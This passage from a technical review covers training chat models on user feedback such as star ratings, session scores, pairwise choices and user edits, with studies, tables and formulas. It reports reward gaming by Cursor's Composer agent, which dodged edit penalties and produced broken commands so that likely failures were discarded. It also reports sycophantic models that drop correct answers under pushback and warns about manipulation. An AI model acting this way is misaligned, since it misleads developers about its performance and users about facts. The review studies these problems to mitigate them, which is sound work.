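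Training directly on delayed approval also carries a risk. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer conversations improve, because the model can then influence a user in several steps. They tried training with up to ten steps, but it was too unstable to test this. Until someone tests it, using delayed answers to check a model seems safer than using them to reward it.

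Dedicated sycophancy tests have the best practical record so far. Anthropic used one to find weak spots and measure improvement, and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 also come partly from targeted tests. But a general test can miss a model that misbehaves only with certain people. Williams and colleagues recommend examining flagged replies to the kinds of prompts used in training. They also compared replies to requests that differed only in the user's character. A developer could routinely make the same comparison, varying the user's opinion, mood or apparent dependence on the assistant, and look for changes in the advice that the facts of the request don't justify.

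Such tests matter only if a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI's testers were right to have doubts, but the company had no rule putting those doubts ahead of a favourable A/B test. Anthropic says that reducing sycophancy is "necessary but not sufficient", because users often ask the assistant to take over their decisions. Its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, so they can miss a person who returns every day for instructions, even if each reply looks reasonable on its own.

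## Numeric ratings

Unlike a thumb, a rating shows how strongly a user approves or objects. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, explain why this matters when choosing between models. In their example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while a rival has slightly better style on two others. The rival wins two to one, although most people would much rather have the medical error fixed. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that learns only which of two replies is better can always find the model people prefer, because such comparisons don't show whether a gain on one prompt outweighs a loss on another.

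Star ratings record how much a user liked a reply, but a developer who calculates with them assumes that users mean the same thing by the same number and that the steps are equal, so that going from one star to two is as large an improvement as going from four to five. Neither assumption is safe. Whitfill and Slocum asked paid labellers how much they would pay for the better of two replies, because five dollars is worth five times as much as one. The payments were hypothetical, and each judgement took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. Few users of a chat product would answer such a question, so developers mostly have to correct the star ratings they get.

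### The eBay field test

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to train a translation model on star ratings from ordinary users. eBay's software had translated product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the original and were asked to rate the translation out of five stars. The data included about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, which the researchers averaged. Half of all titles had a rating of five stars.

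Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the titles, using written definitions for each number of stars. Their average ratings had essentially no correlation with the users' averages (−0.05). But the experts also agreed only weakly among themselves, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they were a poor standard for judging the users.

Another three experts had the easier task of marking whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. Their agreement with one another was much higher, at 0.45, and by majority vote they accepted 42.3% of the ratings. They tended to accept the high ratings and reject the low ones. In one case, users gave a title for bush beans an average of one star, while experts rated it 4.66.

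The researchers treated the stars as rewards in reinforcement learning, and they also used highly rated translations as examples for the model to copy. The table gives the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

| Training on the eBay log | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 |
| Stars as rewards | 28.2 |
| Randomised stars as rewards | 28.2 |
| Copying titles with five stars | 34.4 |
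| Copying the same number of random titles | 34.2 |
| Copying all titles | 34.5 |
| Rewarding words from shoppers' searches | 34.5 |

Real star ratings worked no better than random ones. The starting model had never seen product titles, so it improved a great deal by learning to imitate eBay's existing translations, whatever their ratings. Selecting only the five-star titles gave no reliable further gain.

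A reward model trained on the stars didn't help either. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with real ratings held out from its training. Training against it raised the predicted ratings but not translation quality, because it overrated translations with serious faults.

The feedback in the last row came from 164,065 cases in which a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title. Training rewarded the model for using the shopper's own words. For example, a shopper looking for a bicycle lock might search for "candado" and get a title that said "cerradura". The BLEU score was about the same as with copying alone, but a measure of how well titles matched the searches rose from 63 to 68. The starting model had scored 46. The search words were therefore useful as well as the click, and they mainly improved the model's choice of vocabulary.

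Kreutzer and colleagues suggest several reasons the star ratings may have been unreliable. Shoppers may have rated the product, its photo or their experience with eBay instead of the translation, and some may have given false ratings on purpose. Nobody had told them what three or four stars meant, so one person could have judged whether the Spanish read well and another whether it was accurate.

Some of these problems should be smaller in a chat product. A chat reply is usually what the user came for, while a shopper came to buy something and may barely have cared about the translation. Product titles are also strings of keywords that even experts found hard to rate. But chat replies are longer and can fail in more ways, and normally only one person sees each reply, so a developer can't average several opinions. The eBay result is a good reason to compare real stars with shuffled ones before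 relying on them, but it doesn't prove that stars are useless in chat.

### Ratings cluster at the top

Five-star ratings were common on YouTube as well as eBay. YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* reported that the overwhelming majority of its videos had five stars, and attributed this to people rating videos they love and ignoring the rest. YouTube later removed the stars from its video pages, according to eWeek's *YouTube Simplifies UI*.

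*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) found a similar pattern in conversations with Gunrock, a social chatbot for Amazon's Alexa speakers. At the end of each conversation, the chatbot asked users how likely they were to talk to it again, on a scale of one to five. Of 3,608 conversations about films, users gave 44% a five and 11% a one. The high ratings were also unreliable, since an expert gave a four or lower to 27 of 50 conversations that users had rated five.

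Larger differences meant more. Experts compared pairs of conversations without giving stars, and the researchers checked their choices against the users' ratings.

| Difference between the users' ratings | Experts preferred the lower-rated conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 45% |
| 2 stars | 38% |
| 3 stars | 22% |
| 4 stars | 16% |

A one-star difference was therefore little better than a coin toss. A developer who builds preference pairs from ratings could require a gap of at least three stars, though this would discard most of the data.

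Liang and colleagues kept more of the ratings data by smoothing it, replacing each rating with the average for similar conversations. They later removed ratings that seemed to make the model worse. The resulting model agreed with the experts on 89.2% of test pairs. Smoothing can't remove an error that most users share, and neither can training a reward model on clicks.

### Strict and lenient users

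People also use the same scale differently. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants rated chat replies with a slider. *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on that dataset, explains that the slider ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and hid the underlying numbers so they wouldn't influence people. Different people's scores for the same reply were still further apart than one person's scores for identical replies.

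The usual correction is to subtract each user's average from their ratings. Suppose one user gives 5, 5, 5 and 4 stars, and another gives 3, 2, 3 and 1. The lenient user's average is 4.75, so the 4 becomes −0.75 and counts as a complaint. The strict user's average is 2.25, so a 3 becomes +0.75 and counts as praise. The strict user's 3 now ranks above the lenient user's 4.

Centring fails for people who rate only once. Their average equals their only rating, so the result is always zero, whether they gave one star or five. The developer can avoid this by shrinking each user's average towards the average of all users:

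$$\hat\mu_u=\frac{n\,\bar r_u+k\,\bar r}{n+k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of ratings from user $u$, $\bar r_u$ is that user's average, and $\bar r$ is the average for everyone. The constant $k$ controls the shrinkage, and a sensible value is the variance of ratings within one user divided by the variance of users' true averages. If users differ greatly, $k$ is small and each user's own average counts for more. The next table uses an overall average of 4 and $k=1$.

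| User's ratings | Rating to interpret | Minus overall average | Minus own average | Minus shrunken average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.6 |
| 3, 2, 3, 1 | 3 | −1 | +0.75 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The single two-star rating now counts as a complaint, but a weaker one than if the developer knew this user was typical. As the user submits more ratings, $\hat\mu_u$ moves closer to the user's own average.

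Some developers also divide by the user's standard deviation, which corrects for people who use only part of the scale. This requires even more ratings per person, and it is impossible when a user always gives five stars, because the standard deviation is zero.

Centring can also remove real differences in quality. Someone who asks mostly hard questions may give low ratings because the replies are bad, but centring adjusts those ratings as if the person were strict. The problem is worst in an A/B test where each user sees only one version. If the developer subtracts each user's average rating during the test, both versions will average exactly zero. Better options are to compare the raw averages, because random assignment already balances strict and lenient users, or to centre on ratings from before the test.

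### Learning the distance between stars

The simplest way to train a reward model on ratings is to treat the stars as numbers and minimise the squared error of its predictions. This penalises mistaking one star for two as much as mistaking four for five. When ratings are skewed, the model also tends to predict values near the average for everything, as Kreutzer and colleagues saw at eBay.

Another option is to split the scale into good and bad and use the methods for thumbs. This avoids assuming that the steps between ratings are equal, but it discards most of the information about how good or bad a conversation was. The result also depends on where the scale is split. If four and five stars count as good, 62% of the Gunrock conversations are good, but if only five stars do, the share is 44%.

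Ordinal regression keeps the order of the stars without fixing the distances between them. The reward model gives each reply a score $s(x,y)$ that can be any number. Four thresholds, $\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3<\zeta_4$, divide the number line into five bands, one for each rating. In the most common version, the probability that a rating $z$ is at most $k$ stars is

$$P(z\le k\mid x,y)=\sigma\big(\zeta_k-s(x,y)\big).$$

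The probability of exactly three stars is the probability of at most three minus the probability of at most two. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together to make the observed ratings as probable as possible.

Suppose the learned thresholds are −3, −2.5, −1 and 1. A reply with a score of 0 then has a 27% chance of five stars, and one with a score of 2 has a 73% chance. The two-star band is 0.5 wide and the four-star band is 2 wide, so a reply's score must rise four times as much to cross the four-star band. A developer who treated the ratings as plain numbers would be assuming that the bands are equally wide.

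In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on graded comparisons, in which annotators recorded how much better one reply was than another. They compared it with methods that require the developer to set the step sizes by hand. Their best version had the highest overall score in seven of twelve combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The advantage is modest, but the developer no longer has to guess the step sizes.

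They also moved the training labels by one step to imitate annotators who use the scale wrongly. Even when they moved all the labels, the reward model's accuracy hardly changed, because the thresholds moved too. So it doesn't matter much if all users are too generous by the same amount. One set of thresholds can't correct for differences between users, so the developer can add an offset $b_u$ for each user, which gives $\sigma(\zeta_k-s(x,y)-b_u)$, and shrink it towards zero for users with few ratings. This combines centring and ordinal regression in one model.

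A single score still can't represent a reply that half of users love and half hate. Ordinal regression would place it in the middle and predict too many average ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a full probability distribution over quality levels, which could in principle show such a split. The model improved results on four benchmarks by 2.9% to 7.4%, but it was designed mainly to make reward models more accurate, not to detect divided opinions.

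Once a rating is on a suitable scale, it can train the policy directly. The method of Richemond and colleagues minimises

$$\Big(r-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the rating and $V(x)$ the learned baseline for the prompt. A reply becomes more probable if its rating is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. The size of the change depends on the units, so doubling all the ratings has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A developer who skips the corrections above will push the policy hardest on the ratings of people who use the extremes of the scale.

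### One score for a whole conversation

Many products ask for a rating only at the end of a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes asks how Claude is doing in the current session, and users can answer 1, 2 or 3, or dismiss the question. Anthropic describes the survey as a measure of product satisfaction. The company records only the answer, not the conversation, and says it cannot use the answers to train models. Session ratings can show that satisfaction has fallen after an update, but not which replies caused the fall.

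A developer who does keep the conversation has to decide how much each reply contributed to the rating. Suppose a user asks for a summary, a table and an email, and gives the conversation two stars because the summary contains the wrong growth figure. Assigning two stars to every reply would penalise a good table and email for an error in the summary.

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) treats the score as a sum of rewards for the individual replies:

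$$R\approx\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_\theta(s_t,a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the reply at turn $t$ and $s_t$ is the conversation before it. A conversation with ten replies provides one equation with ten unknowns, so many different divisions fit. The developer can narrow them down by training one reward model on thousands of conversations. If wrong figures appear mostly in conversations with low ratings, while good tables appear in all kinds, the model can learn to blame the figures. It can't separate things that nearly always occur together.

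Using a sum also makes each reply's score depend on the length of the conversation. Five stars divided equally between two replies gives each 2.5, but with ten replies each gets 0.5. Replies in long conversations would then score lower even if users liked the conversations equally, unless the developer uses an average instead.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) used a language model to divide a conversation's final score among its remarks. The conversations were recorded video calls between people, who had rated how positive they felt afterwards. The researchers gave the model the transcript and the score, and asked it to assign each remark a positive or negative share so that the shares added up to the score. They then trained a small reward model on the shares.

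This reward model predicted the totals much more accurately than older methods did, with a squared error of 25, compared with 172 for the best older method. But the text-only version gave no higher rewards to remarks that listeners met with a positive facial expression. Learning to match the totals did not guarantee that it credited the right remarks.

The researchers also used the rewards to train a chat model and asked crowdworkers which of several models they would most like to talk to again. The model trained on the language model's shares got 20% of the choices, the same model without this training got 16%, and a version trained with an older method that used only the total scores got 2%. Dividing the credit badly can evidently be worse than not training on the ratings at all. That finding matters more than the exact percentages, because the researchers trained each model only once and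 people who talk to each other on video may behave differently from chatbot users.

Before dividing a conversation's score among its replies, a developer should check whether the score reflects them. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) compared Alexa users' final ratings with the praise and complaints they had spoken during the conversation, and found no correlation. If users' comments don't match their final scores, a more elaborate way of dividing those scores is unlikely to recover what they thought of each reply.

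### Ratings against pairwise choices

Many researchers expect people to find it easier to choose between two replies than to rate one with a number. After the eBay study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this with students fluent in German and English. Sixteen students rated 800 translations of talks from one to five, and 14 others chose between the same translations in 400 pairs. Some items appeared twice to test whether students agreed with their own earlier judgements.

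| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between students | 0.23, or 0.28 after correction | 0.24 |
| Students' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Reward model's correlation with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| BLEU after training (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The correction centred each student's ratings and divided them by that student's standard deviation. Pairwise choices seemed more consistent within one person, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant.

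The ratings led to better training, though probably not because the students gave them more reliably. When the researchers replaced the students' judgements with artificial ones calculated from correct translations, ratings still did better, scoring 28.2 against 27.8. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the training method or from the extra information in a number. The experiment also shows that a five-point scale can work when people have instructions and concentrate on the task. By contrast, the eBay ratings were too noisy to learn from at all, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020).

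The two formats can also give conflicting results. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate replies from one to seven and separately had people choose between them. When they converted the ratings into choices by picking the higher-rated reply, the two sets of choices matched in only 41% of 500 comparisons.

The disagreement is milder than it sounds, because it includes cases where one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Those made up 45% of the comparisons, and the formats produced opposite winners in only 14%. Some of those conflicts would have occurred even with a single format, since people often disagree about close comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, however, the format seems to have mattered. People choosing between two replies preferred the dense one because the other was dull, while those rating the replies marked the dense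 one down for not following the instructions.

The format of the test can influence which training method appears to win. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both produced by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people judged the results by choosing, the choice-based model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-based model by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the choice-based model improved it by 4.3 points and the rating-based model by 5. A developer who trains on star ratings and reports only an improvement in star ratings may be overstating the benefit.

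In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had paid annotators rate two replies to the same prompt for helpfulness and other qualities, then choose the better one and record how much better it was. When two replies had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale therefore misses many small differences that people notice when they compare replies directly.

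Even so, the reward models were almost equally accurate. The one trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on a standard benchmark, and the best one trained from scratch on choices scored 92.7. Training on choices gave that score when strong preferences counted for more, and 91.5 without the weighting. Training first on ratings and then on weighted choices gave 93.7, which suggests that each format contains information the other lacks.

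Ratings also have a practical advantage. Wang and colleagues note that a model trained on them predicts scores with a fixed meaning, so a developer can discard every reply below a chosen score, which isn't possible with a model trained on pairs. But these ratings came from several annotators per reply, who followed guidelines and saw both replies together. A user who gives a reply three stars is one person with no guidelines and no second reply to compare, so the near tie between the formats may not hold for feedback from a live product.

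## Corrections and edits

A correction gives the developer a finished alternative to the model's reply, but it takes the user more work than a thumb, rating or comment. A model trained to copy corrections will also learn the users' mistakes along with their improvements.

### How developers obtain corrections

A developer can ask for a correction in the chat, offer a text box for one after a thumbs-down, or record the changes users make to a draft before they use it. Users have more reason to be careful when they edit a draft, because they need the result themselves, while filling in a box mainly helps the developer.

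Most corrections in ordinary chats are probably follow-up messages. In *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they usually correct mistakes in a chat by sending a follow-up message, and 35.3% said they edit an earlier message. The percentages fit a group of only 17 people, so they are very rough. But they suggest that a log will contain many messages like "it should be 21%" and few rewritten summaries.

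The product's design can make corrections easier to give. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering specific alternatives where possible, because free text takes more effort. A user correcting the faulty summary of the annual report could click on the growth figure and choose from the percentages in the report. The guidelines also recommend letting users revise their corrections, in which case the developer should train only on the final version.

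### The self-feeding chatbot

Hancock and colleagues built a self-feeding chatbot that used a classifier to decide when to ask for a correction. The classifier estimated satisfaction from the user's latest message, such as "What are you talking about?" If the estimate fell below 0.5, the chatbot replied "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?", stored the answer and asked for a new topic. After training on 1,000 rated examples, the classifier detected dissatisfaction with an F1 score of 0.84. Asking whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say would have scored at most 0.56, because the chatbot was often confident when it was wrong.

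Many of the corrections could not be used as replies as written. In a sample of 200, 53% were sentences the chatbot could have said word for word, 24.5% contained a reply inside a suggestion ("you could say..."), 14.5% were instructions such as "answer the question about having children!", and 8% listed several options. Hancock and colleagues left the corrections uncleaned and trained the chatbot to predict them as a separate task, using the same network that chose its normal replies.

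When its conversation partner seemed satisfied, the chatbot used the partner's next message as a training example of human conversation. The test was to pick a person's actual reply from 20 candidates.

| Data added from the chatbot's conversations | Accuracy with 20,000 human examples | Accuracy with 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied partners | 35.4% | 45.0% |
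| 60,000 corrections | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Both | 39.7% | 46.3% |

On average, 20,000 corrections helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied partners, probably because each correction addressed a mistake. Fresh corrections helped slightly more than old ones. When the researchers retrained the chatbot halfway through collecting 40,000 corrections, its final accuracy was 0.4 points higher. But training on the chatbot's own replies lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 22.7%, even though the researchers kept only replies that seemed to satisfy the partner.

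The gains are large only when other training data is scarce. The chatbot also chose its replies from a fixed list, and paid crowdworkers are more likely than ordinary users to answer when a chatbot asks for help.

### Three ways to train on one edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single edit can train a model in three ways. Let $y$ be the original summary and $y'$ the user's version, which corrects the growth figure and cuts 80 words.

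Supervised fine-tuning can use the user's corrected response $y'$ as the target. It minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$, so the policy learns to write the corrected 100-word summary, including any faults the user left in it.

A developer can treat a user's edit as a preference pair, with the edited version as the better reply and the original as the worse one, and train on it with the ordinary DPO loss, setting $y_w=y'$ and $y_l=y$. The edited version only has to be better than the original, even if it still has flaws. For example, if a user shortens a summary and corrects its errors, the policy learns to favour the edited summary over the original.

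The developer can turn an edit into a cost $c$ by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn $y$ into $y'$ (the Levenshtein distance) and dividing by the length of $y$. Cutting 80 words from the 180-word summary and replacing one takes 81 changes, so $c$ is 0.45. The developer trains a cost model $f$ to predict $c$ by minimising $(f(x,y)-c)^2$, then uses reinforcement learning to minimise $\mathbb{E}[f(x,y)]$ plus the usual penalty for drift, weighted by $\beta$. This trains the policy on how much editing the summary needed, but not on the text the user wrote.

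If a user changes only a figure in an overlong response, supervised fine-tuning on the edited version also reinforces the excess length. In DPO, the terms for the words before the figure cancel out because both versions contain those words in the same context. The terms for the words after it nearly cancel too, so most of the training signal concerns the figure. DPO therefore does little to reinforce the excess length, but it doesn't teach the policy to fix it either.

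### Why the size of an edit misleads

The number of words a user changes is a poor measure of how bad a reply was. Replacing "12%" with "21%" is a one-word edit that can fix a serious error, while making a stiff summary friendlier might mean changing 60 words.

The policy that minimises the cost objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c/\beta}$. The next table shows how strongly that policy, with $\beta=0.1$, would favour a summary that needs no editing over one with each fault, if the reference model were equally likely to write either.

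| Fault | Words changed | Cost | How strongly the policy favours the faultless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong growth figure | 1 of 180 | 0.006 | 1.06 times |
| Stiff tone | 60 of 180 | 0.33 | 28 times |

Training would mostly change the policy's tone and barely correct the figure. Small edits can matter even more in code. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe an error that removes the final condition from a database command, which then deletes every account instead of only the inactive ones. A user would fix it by adding a few words.

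A developer could give extra weight to changes in numbers, names and words such as "not", or have a language model grade how serious each change is. The developer would need to check those grades. Training on preference pairs with DPO avoids part of the problem because DPO doesn't use the size of the edit.

### The assumption that edits improve a reply

Misra and colleagues assume that users tend to edit towards better replies. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user turns $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy. The assumption, which they call the balance equation, is

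$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the ideal policy is nine times as likely to write the corrected summary as the faulty one. Users must then be nine times as likely to change the faulty summary into the corrected one as to do the reverse. The equation implies that the pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model, which justifies using DPO even though a person wrote one of the two replies.

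The ideal policy in this theory best balances reducing editing and staying close to the reference model, so it isn't necessarily accurate. If most users wrongly believed that sales grew by 12%, they would change a correct 21% to 12%, and a policy that learned this error would produce responses that need less editing.

The equation can also fail when users are right. Suppose they are 500 times as likely to change 12% to 21% as to change 21% to 12%. The ideal policy would have to favour 21% by the same factor, but the costs in the table give a factor of only about 1.06. A much smaller $\beta$ would allow a factor of 500, but would also make the preference for a friendlier tone far too strong.

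### How the methods compared

In theory, the methods have different weaknesses. Supervised fine-tuning works well if a single edit usually brings a reply close to the ideal. If users fix only some of the faults, more data won't bring the policy's replies to the ideal, because it is learning to copy partly corrected replies. DPO can improve on partial edits, but it needs a log that covers the kinds of replies the new policy will write. Learning a cost works well when the cost is easy to predict. Misra and colleagues didn't test their cost method because it was hard to implement.

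They tested the others with language models acting as users. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and a larger model edited them to fit hidden preferences such as "bullet points" or "second person narrative". "Strong" users applied every preference for a document, while "weak" users applied only some. In the final test of 200 requests per task, all users were strong. The table shows the average number of changes per word of the reply, so lower is better.

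| Method | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

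As predicted, supervised fine-tuning on summaries helped much less when the edits came from weak users. In one setting, DPO did worse than no training. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, although the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring. One possible reason is that the DPO loss can fall while the original and corrected texts both become less likely, as long as the original's probability falls further. Adding the supervised loss directly rewards the corrected text, which may be why the combined loss did so well on summaries.

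The last method trains a separate model with each loss and uses an algorithm to choose among them for each request. The algorithm mostly picks the model whose output has needed the least editing so far, but sometimes tries the others. This method wasn't the best in any of the four settings, but its largest gap to the best method was 0.16, the same as for the combined loss, compared with 0.58 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.87 for DPO. The results were similar when a different language model simulated the users in the test.

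These simulated users never gave up on a bad draft, and their preferences were about style. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about learning a style from patient editors, but it doesn't show how the methods handle factual errors.

### JUICER: making corrections from complaints

Users complain far more often than they supply a better reply. JUICER, a method from Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, uses a small number of real corrections to learn how to write more of them. It has four steps:

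1. Train a classifier to recognise satisfactory replies, and a "corrector" that turns a bad reply into a good one using the conversation and the user's complaint.
2. Use the classifier to label the replies that users didn't mark.
3. Have the corrector write 60 new versions of each bad reply and keep the one the classifier rates highest. If it rates them all as bad, discard the example.
4. Retrain the chatbot on the good replies and the new corrections.

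Some complaints, such as "You are talking nonsense!", show that a reply was bad but not what the chatbot should have said instead. Shi and colleagues therefore kept only cases in which the complaint resembled the chatbot's next reply, which suggested that the chatbot had been able to act on the complaint. About 62% of cases met this condition.

One study used conversations in which crowdworkers had judged every reply, but hid 80% of the marks and corrections to imitate a real log. This left 1,376 corrections written by people. Crowdworkers then talked to the retrained chatbots and marked each reply.

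| Training | Good replies | Overall rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Human corrections only | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER, also trained to avoid bad replies | 45.5% | 3.34 |

The best version came close to the 47.0% that the researchers reached using all the marks and corrections. The generated corrections gave a modest gain over human corrections alone, and the overall rating rose only when the chatbot also learned from bad replies.

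The main doubt is whether JUICER would work with real users. Shi and colleagues assumed that people explained every bad reply and were honest. On their own data, the classifier's accuracy was about 96%, with good and bad replies counting equally. On conversations from the public BlenderBot 3, it fell to about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier also chooses the corrections, so its errors would end up in the training data.

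A generated correction should also be better than a fresh answer from an equally capable model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that such corrections weren't always better when a strong model rewrote a weaker one's replies.

### Learning one person's preferences

If a user always turns paragraphs into bullet points, the developer can adapt the model to that user without changing it for everyone else. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework that describes a user's preferences in words and adds the description to the prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, so the developer doesn't need to train and safety-test a separate model for each person. The user can also read and change the description.

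After each substantial user edit, the CIPHER algorithm uses a language model to infer a preference that would explain the change. It stores a description of that preference with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones and combines their descriptions, for instance "bullet points, brief". This lets a person have one style for emails to friends and another for reports to a manager.

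GPT-4 wrote the texts and simulated the user in tests of 200 rounds. The best versions of CIPHER reduced the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. But a model given the true preferences needed about 80% less editing than CIPHER on both tasks. Applying one general preference to all documents produced worse summaries than no learning. In a small check, three people edited 20 texts to fit preferences they had been given. They made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's texts as to those from the model given the preferences.

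The developer still has to decide which edits reflect personal taste. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide each message into parts and compare them with the original request. If every valid answer would need the change, it becomes part of the model's default behaviour. If the change is optional, a separate component learns when to apply it. The model learns nothing from unrelated requests. In the summary example, the correct figure and the 100-word limit belong in the default behaviour because both follow from the request. Dropping the sentence about staff costs is probably optional.

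Some corrections should apply only to the current task. A user who asks for one summary in French may not want the next one in French. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that updates stored facts and preferences when users correct them, but does not store corrections that concern only the current task.

### Coding assistants

The best-documented products that learn from edits are coding tools. GitHub trained a model for its Copilot assistant to predict a programmer's next edit. It first used finished code changes from pull requests, but that model was too cautious and did worse than an ordinary language model. Finished changes don't show the order of the edits, the abandoned attempts or when the right choice was to do nothing. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, and a small, carefully selected set worked better than a larger one.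 Later versions also used reinforcement learning with a language model as the grader.

In A/B tests, the update released that May raised the share of suggestions that programmers accepted by 23.2%, and the November update raised it by another 26.5%. But the updated models also made 18.8% fewer suggestions in May and 24.5% fewer in November. The total number of accepted suggestions, estimated by multiplying the two changes, stayed the same in May and fell by about 4% in November. Programmers also hid fewer suggestions, so the updates probably reduced interruptions more than they increased useful help.

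Other tools learn from whether users accept a suggestion, which is behaviour rather than a correction. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor, a code editor, trains its suggestion model on what users accept and reject, and releases new versions several times a day. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day.

A reward that depends on edits can also encourage a model to avoid making them. Cursor reports that its coding agent, Composer, learned to avoid a penalty by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Composer also learned to produce broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding examples with broken commands. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

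### When the user is wrong

There seems to be no good public figure for how often users' corrections in real chats are wrong. The rate must depend on how good the model is. As an invented example, suppose users mistakenly "correct" 2% of a model's true statements and properly correct 20% of its false ones.

| True statements | Wrong corrections per 1,000 statements | Right corrections per 1,000 statements | Share of corrections that are wrong |
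|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 40 | 29% |
| 95% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 99% | 20 | 2 | 91% |

As the model improves, mistaken corrections make up more and more of the data, even if users are as careful as before. Users may also catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. *ChatBench* (2025) found that people were much more likely to reach the right answer after the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong one than after GPT-4o did. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did worse when the chatbot's first answer was wrong.

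Models often accept wrong corrections. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which chat models dropped a correct answer in 10% to 80% of cases when asked "Are you sure?" Recent models do better but still make this mistake. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct engineering solution along with a message insisting it was wrong. On problems they had solved themselves, proprietary models rejected the correct solution in 12.4% of cases. Gemini 4 Argon did so in 1.6% and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro in 25.5%.

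Suggesting a wrong answer to a model reduces its accuracy more when the suggestion includes a convincing explanation. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), two ways of suggesting a wrong answer reduced accuracy by 7% and 11%. Adding a plausible but wrong justification reduced it by 34%.

Pushback can also help, because a model may find a real mistake when it reconsiders. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule. If a model is right at first with probability $a$, repairs a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

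$$(1-a)\,c-a\,k.$$

Pushback therefore helps only if $a<c/(c+k)$. The small model Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, so pushback could help only if its starting accuracy was below 76%. Its accuracy started at 66% and rose by 5.7 points. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, it corrected far fewer mistakes and accuracy fell slightly. Before training on answers that a model revised after a complaint, developers can use this rule to check whether the revisions fix more answers than they spoil.

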